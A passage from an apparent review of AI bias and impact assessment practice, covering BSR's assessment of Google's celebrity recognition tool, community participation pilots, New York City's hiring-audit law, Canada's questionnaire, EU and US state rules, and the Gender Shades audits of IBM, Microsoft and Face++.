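Google also commissioned BSR, the consultancy that had assessed Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar, to assess a single product. The product identifies celebrities in film and video, so that a studio can search its archive for an actor. BSR worked with Google's product team during development. It based its method on the United Nations' principles for business and human rights, consulted independent experts and people whom the tool might affect, and gave particular attention to vulnerable people. BSR's public summary, *Google Celebrity Recognition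 API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), doesn't give the number of people consulted. Google paid for the assessment, and BSR kept editorial control.

Celebrities may not seem vulnerable, but BSR pointed out that they can suffer discrimination and harassment on a much larger scale than most people, and that some never properly understood what they were consenting to. It recommended limits in four areas, and Google said it intended to adopt them:

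| Subject | BSR's concern | Google's intended limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a celebrity | Nobody agrees on a definition, so the database could include children | Only people whose main profession involves voluntarily being the subject of public media attention |
| Consent | A celebrity might be in the database against their will | Celebrities can ask Google to remove them |
| Customers | A customer might misuse the tool | Only approved companies in entertainment, media or sport that declare a permitted use |
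| Content | News, amateur video and security footage carry more risk than mainstream film | Only professionally filmed material that the customer owns or has adequate consent to use |

Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee (2019) confirm in *Google's Human Rights by Design*, an article by BSR staff, that Google adopted all four limits before launch. Google's terms of service include the narrow definition of a celebrity, according to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud launches Celebrity Recognition service*. Google Cloud's application form restricts the tool to media and entertainment companies, or partners they approve, and to professionally produced content.

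Enforcement is less certain. BSR acknowledged that Google can see little of what its customers do with the tool. It therefore recommended training, and regular discussions with customers about real uses and possible misuse, but reported no commitment from Google to either.

The work has a large gap as a bias assessment because BSR did not review data on the tool's performance, which went through a separate review at Google. BSR mentioned that such a tool might identify people of some races more accurately than others, but listed this among the risks for the whole industry, and none of the four limits would reduce it. A studio could follow all four limits and its archive search could still miss Black actors, who might then appear in fewer clips and compilations.

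To find out, a team would need to measure how often the tool misses a celebrity who is in the scene and how often it gives someone the wrong name, separately for each group. It should count people as well as scenes. If the tool missed 60 of 1,000 appearances by darker-skinned actors and 20 of 1,000 by lighter-skinned actors, it might be worse at recognizing darker-skinned actors in general, or the gap might come from two or three actors with old reference photographs. New photographs would fix the second problem but probably not the first.

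### Who speaks for the affected groups

EARR's members know a lot about affected groups, but Google chose them for their expertise. People affected by a product, such as rejected job applicants, didn't appoint them and can't replace them. Smith-Loud and colleagues acknowledge that "community" is a contested word, and their own use of it came to include "trusted partners" who share the goal of advancing equity. Those partners are a very different group from the people a product affects.

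Consulting organisations still has advantages. An advocate who has handled hundreds of cases can see patterns that a single applicant could not, and she can criticise an employer without risking a job application of her own. Google's teams learned from EARR about redlining, the practice of denying loans or services to whole neighbourhoods, often because of race. Someone who knows what it is like to be refused a loan may not know that history.

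Data & Society set up its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab in May 2023 to try out assessments in which affected people take part. The lab's staff came to think of their work as "impact engagement", according to Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024). The Zuzi workshops were one of the lab's first three pilots. Another concerned Zenith, a chatbot that offers tarot readings and relationship advice and belongs to a company owned by a private equity firm (Data & Society, *Pilot 3 Case Report*, 2025). The remaining pilot concerned cameras that the city of San José, California, was testing on its streets, and Young and Kneese's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2025) describes it.

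The lab reached people whom an expert panel would leave out, but it missed others:

| Pilot | Who took part | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Zuzi | Six survivors, eight social workers and service providers, two police officers and others | Children, rural survivors outside Kwanele's network, people in remote or non-English-speaking areas |
| Zenith | 28 students at a private university in San Francisco | Younger teenagers, older adults, and the psychics whose work the chatbot might replace |
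| San José | Residents, mainly people working for immigrant rights | The city contacted organisations for homeless people separately |

Kwanele invited the participants for the assessment of its own chatbot, so people who distrusted Kwanele were probably less likely to come. Still, Data & Society published a list of those it had failed to reach. The public accounts of EARR and the celebrity tool contain no such list, and adding one would be an easy improvement.

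The lab has since turned its methods into a guide for city staff, nonprofits and companies, Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026). It recommends two sessions with each group: a 90-minute introduction to AI, and a short presentation of the system followed by an hour's discussion. It also recommends providing interpreters, childcare, an accessible room, gift cards for participants and a fee for the community organisation. If the retail chain held a session on career gaps without childcare, it would miss many of the people it most needed to hear from.

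Payment also partly answers the objection that companies use participation to get free labour, a worry Reisman and colleagues raised about unpaid checking in 2018. But a gift card doesn't give participants influence, and organisations may have more to gain or lose than their time. *Come to us first* (2024), a study of partnerships between AI teams and community organisations, observes that little is known about what such organisations need and expect, or whether they get it.

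### Whether early advice changes the product

Smith-Loud and colleagues and Data & Society want these conversations to start while a team is still deciding which problem to solve. The celebrity tool is the best evidence that early advice can work. Google had not yet released it, so the company didn't have to take it away from existing customers, and BSR's advice came as rules that lawyers and salespeople could apply. Google also gave up some potential sales. But the advice changed who could use the tool and on what, and BSR didn't ask Google to abandon it.

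Zenith shows how participation can go wrong when a company acts on the criticisms that help it sell the product and ignores the rest. The students worried that users would become dependent on the chatbot, that the company would misuse their private conversations, and that the safeguards for someone in crisis were weak. The company treated the sessions mainly as user testing. It concentrated on improving the chatbot's personalities and, despite the warning about dependence, planned to unlock new ones over time to keep people coming back.

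Zenith's product manager nevertheless thought the assessment was worthwhile. Management had already dismissed many of the risks when colleagues raised them, and the product manager found it "empowering" to have outside researchers document them. Such a document may well be useful to an employee who is losing an internal argument, even if the company still launches on time.

Kwanele was more receptive. It promised to review how Zuzi handled regional differences, update its definitions of abuse and consent, and consider asking for less location data. But it made no formal changes during the assessment, and it was less prepared for the question of whether a chatbot suited this work at all.

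Something did change in San José, but only partly because of the assessment. In July 2023 the city council told staff to test whether object-detection software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. A city vehicle carried cameras through one district, and companies used the images to train software to detect potholes, illegal dumping, tents, and vehicles in which people were living. Residents who took part in the assessment feared that the city would use the software to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing. Greater accuracy would not have answered this objection, and would have made things worse if the city did use the software for punishment.

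While the assessment was under way, *The Guardian* published a front-page article that raised many of the same concerns. After a public outcry, the city dropped tents and lived-in vehicles from the project and concentrated on road safety. Young and Kneese mostly credit the article with getting the city to act. But residents had named road safety as a priority during the assessment, which gave the city an acceptable alternative. By December 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the project as a way to detect road hazards, with 97 per cent accuracy on potholes.

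Young and Kneese conclude that organisations often respond more to political backlash and legal liability than to a community's documented concerns. They want assessors to report directly to senior decision-makers, hold more sessions in public and work with journalists, though they acknowledge that a company may refuse access to assessors who brief reporters. They also think slowing a project down can be a benefit in itself, because it gives staff time to change their minds. City staff told them that an earlier, public assessment could have answered some of the article's concerns.

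In its summary of the pilots, Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* warns that participation can become "symbolism" when nobody has committed to act on the findings. The evidence supports this, but three pilots are too few to show how often it happens. Before the first session, the retail chain could name a manager who must answer every finding in writing and can delay the launch.

### What a dataset leaves out

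*Impact Matters! An Audit Method to Evaluate AI Projects and their Impact* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) describes a way to turn interviews into ratings. The method, called Impact-AI, is an external audit of a finished project and covers sustainability and the public interest as well as discrimination. The auditors first read the project's documents and talk to independent experts in the field. They then hold at least four semi-structured interviews, two with the project lead and two with the technical lead. The interviews cover 68 topics and 218 questions, including who took part in the design, how users can complain and what harms the team considered.

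The auditors code the transcripts in the software MaxQDA, starting with 32 criteria as codes and adding new ones as they go. They rate the project on each criterion on a five-point scale from green to red, so a reader can see where a project is weak without reading all 218 answers. Züger and colleagues had done two audits and planned 15, but they report no results, so it is too early to judge whether different auditors would give the same project the same colours.

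All four required interviews are with the project's own team. The auditors interview users or affected people only if they consider it necessary and relevant. If they assessed the CV screener this way, they could rate participation green because the chain's head of recruitment described a complaints channel convincingly, even if no applicant had ever managed to use it. A bias assessment should require interviews with affected people.

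Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, asked people to vote on the harms they expected from biased AI systems. They wrote short scenarios in which a system for hiring or medical diagnosis had one of five kinds of bias, such as training data that left out part of the population or reliance on a poor proxy. The 251 participants, most of them students of computer science and similar subjects, attended an hour-long lecture. Each then read two scenarios and chose from a list up to two harms they expected for a particular person, such as an applicant or a developer. The researchers also collected votes from GPT-4, which they had used to help draft the scenarios.

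In hiring, 58 per cent of those who judged the scenario about unrepresentative training data predicted that applicants would lose opportunities. The figure was 72 per cent when the developers had tested the system on unrepresentative data. For the applicants' social group, participants more often predicted stereotyping and demeaning treatment. They also expected harm to developers. When the company used a system in a way nobody had designed it for, 56 per cent predicted that a developer would lose control of it. Before collecting any data, a team could use a table of such predictions to choose which harms to investigate.

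The numbers are much less reliable than they look. Each scenario had only about 17 readers, so 58 per cent is about ten people. Tantalaki and colleagues ran eight tests of whether the expected harms differed between kinds of bias. Five were significant at their lenient 10 per cent threshold, where chance would produce about one, so the participants probably did distinguish between the biases. Only one was significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The strongest link they report for developers in hiring is between unrepresentative data and "technology-facilitated violence", which about two people chose. Tantalaki and colleagues admit that participants sometimes picked this harm when the scenario contained no violence. They also say that students' guesses cannot replace the experience of the people in the scenarios.

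A bigger problem is that participants could choose only from the list. Someone who expected applicants to stop applying could not say so. The list also left out broad social harms, such as the reinforcement of existing inequalities, because the researchers found them hard to trace to a particular decision. ECHO therefore lacks the main advantage of an interview, which is that people can bring up something the researcher hadn't thought of.

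For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, who works at IBM Research, and Oguine interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate datasets for red teaming, the practice of trying to make a model misbehave. They point out that most research on red teaming focuses on benchmarks and how often attacks succeed, with little on how people define and create the datasets.

An engineer who hears the complaint about "talk to someone you trust" might test the chatbot Zuzi with a prompt in which a survivor has nobody to turn to. Zuzi would pass if it suggested a shelter, but the shelter may be full, or the survivor may share her phone with the man she wants to leave. The engineer also can't use a prompt to test whether survivors should be using a chatbot at all, which some participants doubted, because every answer would come from a chatbot.

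Engineers still have a good reason to make the dataset, because they can run a prompt on every new version of the model, whereas people may forget a complaint in a meeting note once its author changes jobs. Engineers would lose less if they stored each prompt alongside the testimony behind it (with the speaker's consent) and asked some of the original participants to judge the model's answers. They should also send the objections that don't fit into a prompt to whoever decides whether to release the product.

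## Records of how assessments are done in practice

Researchers have published far more advice on how to assess an AI system for bias than evidence on whether companies follow it. Most of that evidence is about whether someone carried out an assessment. Hardly anyone has measured whether the assessments made any system fairer.

### What developers publish about their models

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) made the largest count of developers' disclosures in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They read 186 reports that developers released alongside new general-purpose models, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each source from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague remark such as "we check for bias", 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test.

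| Subject | Developers' release reports that omit it | Outside evaluations recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

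Two-thirds of the reports therefore contain nothing about bias. One interviewee in the study suggested that hate speech gets more attention because companies worry about their reputations and see toxic output as the bigger threat. This is plausible, since anyone can post a screenshot of a slur, whereas showing a gap in selection rates requires data on many applicants.

Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and outside evaluations scored 2.64. The comparison favours outside evaluations because the researchers found them by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a paper about testing for bias was very unlikely to score zero on bias. Developers' reports were scored even on subjects they didn't cover. Even so, outside evaluators clearly give more detail about their tests, but they can't replace the developer on every subject, since only the developer knows where the training data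 came from or what it paid the people who labelled it.

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' reporting on bias has declined. Meta, for example, published strong bias results for its first two Llama models but only vague remarks for its most recent one, and the researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Across all developers, the average score for bias reporting fell from 0.94 in early 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, but rose to 1.09 in the third quarter, when the sample contained only 11 models.

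Google's 15 models averaged 2.0 for bias and 1.30 across all seven subjects, the highest overall average of any developer. IBM had only two models in the sample, which averaged 1.0 for bias and zero for unequal performance between groups, the subject closest to what a retail chain would need to know about a CV screener.

The researchers also interviewed ten people who develop models at companies and non-profits. One company developer said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The developer also said that evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, but people rarely make up unflattering things about their own employer.

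A high score shows only that a developer described its tests well. A company could earn a 3 by thoroughly describing a benchmark that measures reading ability more than prejudice, while a company that tests carefully without publishing the results would get 0. The study also leaves out deployers, so it doesn't cover whether firms like the retail chain assess the systems they build on these models.

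### The people who fill in the forms

A form can fail because the person completing it misunderstands the question. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 researchers, nearly all at technology companies, about the harm their work might do to society. All but two confused such harm with the ethics of running a study. One researcher, asked about a time their team had tried to assess possible harm, talked about protecting the privacy of research participants.

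Researchers who expected their work to end up in a product took the question more seriously, but they often thought only of existing customers and overlooked people the product would affect indirectly. In the CV example, they would have considered the recruiters but not the applicants. Two others thought an assessment unnecessary because the only danger they could imagine was deliberate misuse, which they trusted governments or company lawyers to prevent. When they worked through a draft form, both identified ways someone could misuse their research by accident, which is modest but direct evidence that a form can make people notice risks they had missed.

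Others had noticed a harm and kept quiet. A junior researcher working on face-swapping software foresaw misuse, especially by people under 18, but didn't mention it because the manager was excited about the project. Another interviewee said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from raising problems. Several said that product teams ignored their advice or had built the research into a feature before the paper describing its limits came out. A better questionnaire wouldn't solve these problems, but it might help if someone with authority read the assessments. An expert whom Deng and colleagues consulted reported a "drastic improvement" in the quality of assessments once staff learned that their manager and some senior executives would read them.

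Deng and colleagues then developed their own 16-question form over seven versions. Fifteen research interns at a large US technology company had a week to complete it for their own projects. They took 81 minutes on average (range 25 to 150) and wrote between 147 and 1,312 words. Twelve agreed that the form had convinced them, or further convinced them, to consider the harm their research might do. One intern, who was designing technology for blind people, had assumed it could do no harm. The intern found unintended consequences and planned to change the design. Another considered job applicants from minorities for the first time.

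Even so, eight of the 15 would not commit to using the form again. The most common complaints were that it was too long and didn't suit every field. One intern said they would fill it in "if properly incentivized", for example if the team were going to discuss it in a meeting.

These results are encouraging, but the test was weak. The interns judged for themselves whether the form had helped, and nobody attempted the same task without it for comparison. The researchers didn't analyse the answers, because the projects were confidential, or check later whether anyone had changed a design. They had wanted to recruit full-time researchers, who were reluctant to spend the time or feared that rivals would copy unpublished work. A company can't expect staff to spend an hour and a half on a form voluntarily before a launch if they won't do it for a study.

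Professional assessors have written much less about their work. *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, by Hasan, Brown and colleagues, is an exception. It draws on four years of assessing systems for clients of the consultancy BABL AI. The team first collects as many possible harms as it can from research, press reports and interviews, without judging them. It then ranks the harms by multiplying the size of each by its likelihood. The team keeps these stages separate so that nobody drops a harm too early because it sounds far-fetched.

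They then do the same calculations for the closest alternative that doesn't use AI. In an earlier example, a CV screener wrongly rejected 25 per cent of qualified men and 40 per cent of qualified women. Suppose that recruiters reading every CV would wrongly reject 35 per cent of the men and 42 per cent of the women. The screener would then be better for both groups, but would widen the gap between them from seven percentage points to 15. Hasan and colleagues would count that as a significant harm. They make the same argument about self-driving cars that hit fewer pedestrians overall but a larger share of people of colour.

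The bias test comes after the ranking, because the assessors can't choose groups and metrics sensibly until they know which harms matter. Once they have agreed the scope with the client, they don't change it. Ideally they would use real CVs from applicants who had stated their own race and gender, but small software companies rarely have these, so the assessors have to make up CVs that target particular failures. They recommend that one person prepare the test data and another run the tests, since adding or removing a few records can change the result. Their own team was too small for that, so they fixed the dataset in advance and required a documented discussion before anyone altered it.

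The most important lesson from Hasan and colleagues is that the advice "may come to nothing" unless the company commits itself to acting on the findings, has a plan for each recommendation and gives the assessors access to senior executives. This is more believable because consultants have a commercial reason to claim otherwise. But Hasan and colleagues don't report how many clients they had, how many followed the advice, or what happened to the people affected. Confidentiality agreements prevented them from describing real cases, so their examples are not from actual assessments.

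### New York City's audit law

Legislators can remove the problem of motivation by making assessments compulsory. New York City did so for hiring software with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have it tested every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The arithmetic is close to the four-fifths comparison, with one difference for tools that give scores. According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the auditor of a tool that selects people calculates the share of each group that it selects. For a tool that scores people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio", and repeats this for sexes, for racial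 and ethnic groups, and for combinations of the two. The law doesn't cover age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

The median is a poor choice for the retail chain. If 54 per cent of men and 46 per cent of women score above it, the published ratio is 0.85. But the chain's recruiters read only the top fifth of CVs. In the first example, 24 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women reached that group, a ratio of 0.63. An auditor could follow the rules exactly without calculating the ratio at the cutoff the recruiters use.

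Few employers have published bias audits of their hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year trying to find every audit. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations, including about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. They may have missed some, because New York City keeps no public register.

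These low numbers don't prove that employers are breaking the law, because the law covers only certain tools and employers have wide latitude to decide whether theirs qualify. A missing audit may mean that the employer uses no such tool, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The published audits are also hard to interpret. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the law lets an auditor pool records from many employers, so a company can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Another 16 per cent used test data. In at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show how the tool treats anyone.

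Wright and colleagues found that 96 per cent of the impact ratios in their audits were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of theirs. The samples differ, but the two figures can be consistent because an audit contains many ratios. If each of 20 independent ratios had a 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, 56 per cent of audits would contain at least one that did. A company can therefore truthfully say that nearly all its results are fine, even if critics are right that most audits contain a warning sign.

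Missing data makes both statements doubtful. In 83 per cent of audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* is the number of people from a group known to have passed, *n* the number known to have applied, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies in this range:

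s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

The lower limit is calculated as if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and failed, and the upper limit as if they all belonged to it and passed. In the worked example, 42 of 100 women and 100 of 200 men passed, giving a ratio of 0.84. If another 60 applicants hadn't stated their sex, the women's rate could be from 26 to 64 per cent. With the men's rate held at 50 per cent, the ratio could be from 0.53 to 1.28.

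By this method, 70 per cent of the published ratios could really be below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the applicants with missing demographic data come from one group. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely. When they assumed that these applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the applicants with known data, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Either figure is too high for anyone to assume that a published ratio of 0.84 is really above 0.8. Yet one auditor announced that tools had "passed" when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

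Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, has been weak. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found few problems, while the comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations at the same companies. The staff also phoned test complaints in to the city's helpline, but most never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, conducts bias audits under the law and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

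The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations on its own initiative, or to investigate the 17 fully. This is a serious mistake, because a rejected applicant can hardly complain about a tool the employer hasn't disclosed.

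WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. The warning concerns the department's work in general, so it is not yet evidence that the department will enforce the hiring law more strictly.

Whether the law has made hiring fairer is unknown, because none of these reviews compared who got interviews before and after it took effect. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law led some employers to stop using the tools altogether. That protects applicants only if the recruiters who replaced the software are less biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit recruiters. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.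 Collecting that information from 2023 would have been more useful, because a comparison with earlier years was still easy then.

### Canada's questionnaire

Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments that want to automate all or part of an administrative decision, such as granting a visa or a benefit, to complete an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The 2025 version had 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department was doing to reduce it.

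Each answer earns points, and the software converts the risk points into a percentage of the maximum. A score of up to 25 per cent puts the system in Level I, up to 50 per cent in Level II, up to 75 per cent in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, the software deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. This deduction would lower a risk score of 56 per cent to 47.6 per cent, moving the system from Level III to Level II.

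The change matters because at Level III a human must make the final decision, while at Level II the department may let the software make it. This ties an assessment to a duty more strongly than anything IBM or Google has published. It also gives departments, which fill in the questionnaire themselves, a reason to choose answers that lower the level.

Many of the mitigation questions are about procedure, such as whether the department will have a documented process for testing its data for bias. A department would earn the same points for having this process whether its tests found a large gap or none. The immigration department, for example, has published an assessment of the model it uses to sort visitor visa applications. The score shows how risky the department considers the model, but not whether equally eligible applicants from different countries have the same chance of quick approval.

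The published assessments also cover only a small part of the government's automation. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario catalogued about 300 automated tools in the federal government, many times the number of published assessments. Not every missing assessment is a violation, because some of the tools were older than the rule or made no decisions about individuals.

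### What the law requires in December 2026

The most ambitious duty is in Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must record how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, what specific harm it could do to those groups, who will oversee the system, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must also notify the regulator of the results.

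The retail chain would not have to do any of this. The Act classes hiring software as high-risk, which brings other duties, but ordinary private employers are not among those Article 27 covers. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the Article 27 duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Even on the original timetable the duty would have applied for only four months, so there is no record worth judging yet.

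Colorado's 2024 AI act went further than any other US state's law, but the state has since replaced it with a scaled-back version. The original would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" and to carry out impact assessments of high-risk systems. CFO Dive reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, arguing that the term was unconstitutionally vague. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed the replacement on 14 May, weeks before the original act was due to take effect.

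Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, and removes every reference to algorithmic discrimination. Lathrop GPM describes the change as a move from risk management and impact assessments towards disclosure and consumer rights. Companies will have to provide information when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about someone. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A rejected job applicant may therefore learn that a model influenced the decision, but the employer need not have checked whether the model rejects women more often than men.

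In April 2025, an executive order made enforcing rules against disparate impact a low priority for federal agencies. It was followed by the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 and the withdrawal of the 1978 hiring guidelines. Private lawsuits remain possible because Congress has not changed the statute.

The federal government also wants AI to be "unbiased", but in a different sense. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it gives "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of the ideology to avoid. That December, the budget office issued instructions for applying these "Unbiased AI Principles". A supplier could satisfy them without comparing results between groups, and a politically neutral model could still give women's CVs lower scores.

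An April 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget still requires federal agencies to do an impact assessment before using "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a main basis for decisions affecting civil rights, employment or access to credit. As in Canada, each agency assesses its own systems.

Some states still have rules aimed at discrimination by AI. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since 1 January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported that California employers that screen candidates with AI face increasingly complex duties. Civil-rights rules in force in California since October 2025 confirm that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated systems,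 and require employers to keep the related records for four years.

California's civil-rights rules don't require employers to test for bias, but they make testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a lawsuit, along with how good and recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. This gives the retail chain a better incentive than New York's law does. If the chain found a ratio of 0.63, filed the report and changed nothing, the report could count against it in court. Advising the chain not to test would also be risky, because the applicant could cite the lack of tests.

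## Harms that outsiders found after release

Joy Buolamwini found one of the best-known failures in commercial AI by accident. As a graduate student at MIT, she was building an art installation that people controlled by moving their heads, but the face-tracking software didn't work reliably for people with darker skin. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, her team had to have a lighter-skinned member demonstrate the installation in public. Buolamwini, who is Black, then submitted photographs of herself to commercial face-analysis programs. Several found no face in some pictures, and when they did find one, they consistently got her gender wrong.

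Discoveries like this show what harm a company failed to prevent, but rarely why. The assessors may not have included the affected group in their tests, or may not have anticipated the harm or the use. Someone may have seen a bad result and done nothing, or the company may not have assessed the product at all. Companies seldom publish their assessments, so outsiders usually have to infer which of these happened.

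### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies a face as male or female. They found that about 80 per cent of the people in one existing collection of test faces and 86 per cent in another had lighter skin, so they built their own collection from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the high share of women in their parliaments and the range of skin colours. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale that the researchers then divided into lighter and darker.

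They ran the tests in April and May 2017. The table gives the share of each group that the software misclassified:

| Group | IBM | Microsoft | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12.1% | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 34.7% | 20.8% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 12.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 7.1% | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time. Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the faces but about 61 per cent of IBM's errors.

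Testing on the older collections would have hidden much of this. In one of them, only 4.4 per cent of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4 per cent were lighter-skinned men. If IBM's software had been tested on that collection and each group's error rate had stayed the same, its overall error rate would have been about 5 per cent instead of 12.

Buolamwini and Gebru considered whether poor photographs explained the gap. The South African pictures were consistent in quality and included people of many skin colours, but IBM's software still misclassified 33.1 per cent of the darker-skinned women in them. The researchers cautioned that face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data might matter as much as skin colour. They used only two gender labels, which they assigned partly by appearance, so the study can't show how the software treats transgender people.

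IBM probably never tested its product on darker-skinned women as a separate group, since none of the three companies had published accuracy figures on standard gender benchmarks in their product documentation. But someone at IBM may have known about the gap and released the product anyway.

### IBM's repair and the second audit

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named them in public the following February. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson software, replied that IBM had a new model, trained on half a million images with a better balance of people. He told MIT Media Lab that IBM had been working on it for eight or nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper". If so, IBM began the work months before it received the results, and someone there may already have noticed the problem. Customers could still buy the old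 version while IBM worked on the new one.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had left out. They measured the gap in error rates between the group each product served best and the group it served worst:

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
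| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The three original companies also made fewer errors overall, so they became fairer without losing accuracy. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues take the comparison as a sign that outside audits can put meaningful pressure on companies. This is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos performed in 2017, and Puri's timeline suggests that IBM would have improved its product somewhat anyway.

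IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97 per cent. The rates differed because IBM counted only the faces on which its software was more than 99 per cent confident. In the first audit the software had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so IBM's rule probably excluded many of the people it was most likely to misclassify. A customer using the software on a crowd would still have to decide how to handle those people.

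IBM's attempt to make its software work equally well for everyone also created a new problem. The company built its *Diversity in Faces* collection from photographs that people had posted on the website Flickr under open licences. Those people didn't know that their photographs would help train face recognition, and IBM never asked them.

Better gender classification doesn't guarantee better face recognition. NIST tested 189 algorithms, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A false match can lead the police to the wrong person, which does far more harm than a wrong guess about gender.

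### IBM's withdrawal from face recognition

In June 2020, two weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress in a letter that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. Meyer (2020) called this the boldest step yet by a large technology company against discriminatory uses of the technology, in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*. Krishna also wrote that sellers and users of AI share a responsibility to test it for bias, particularly when it is used in policing, and to have those tests audited and reported.

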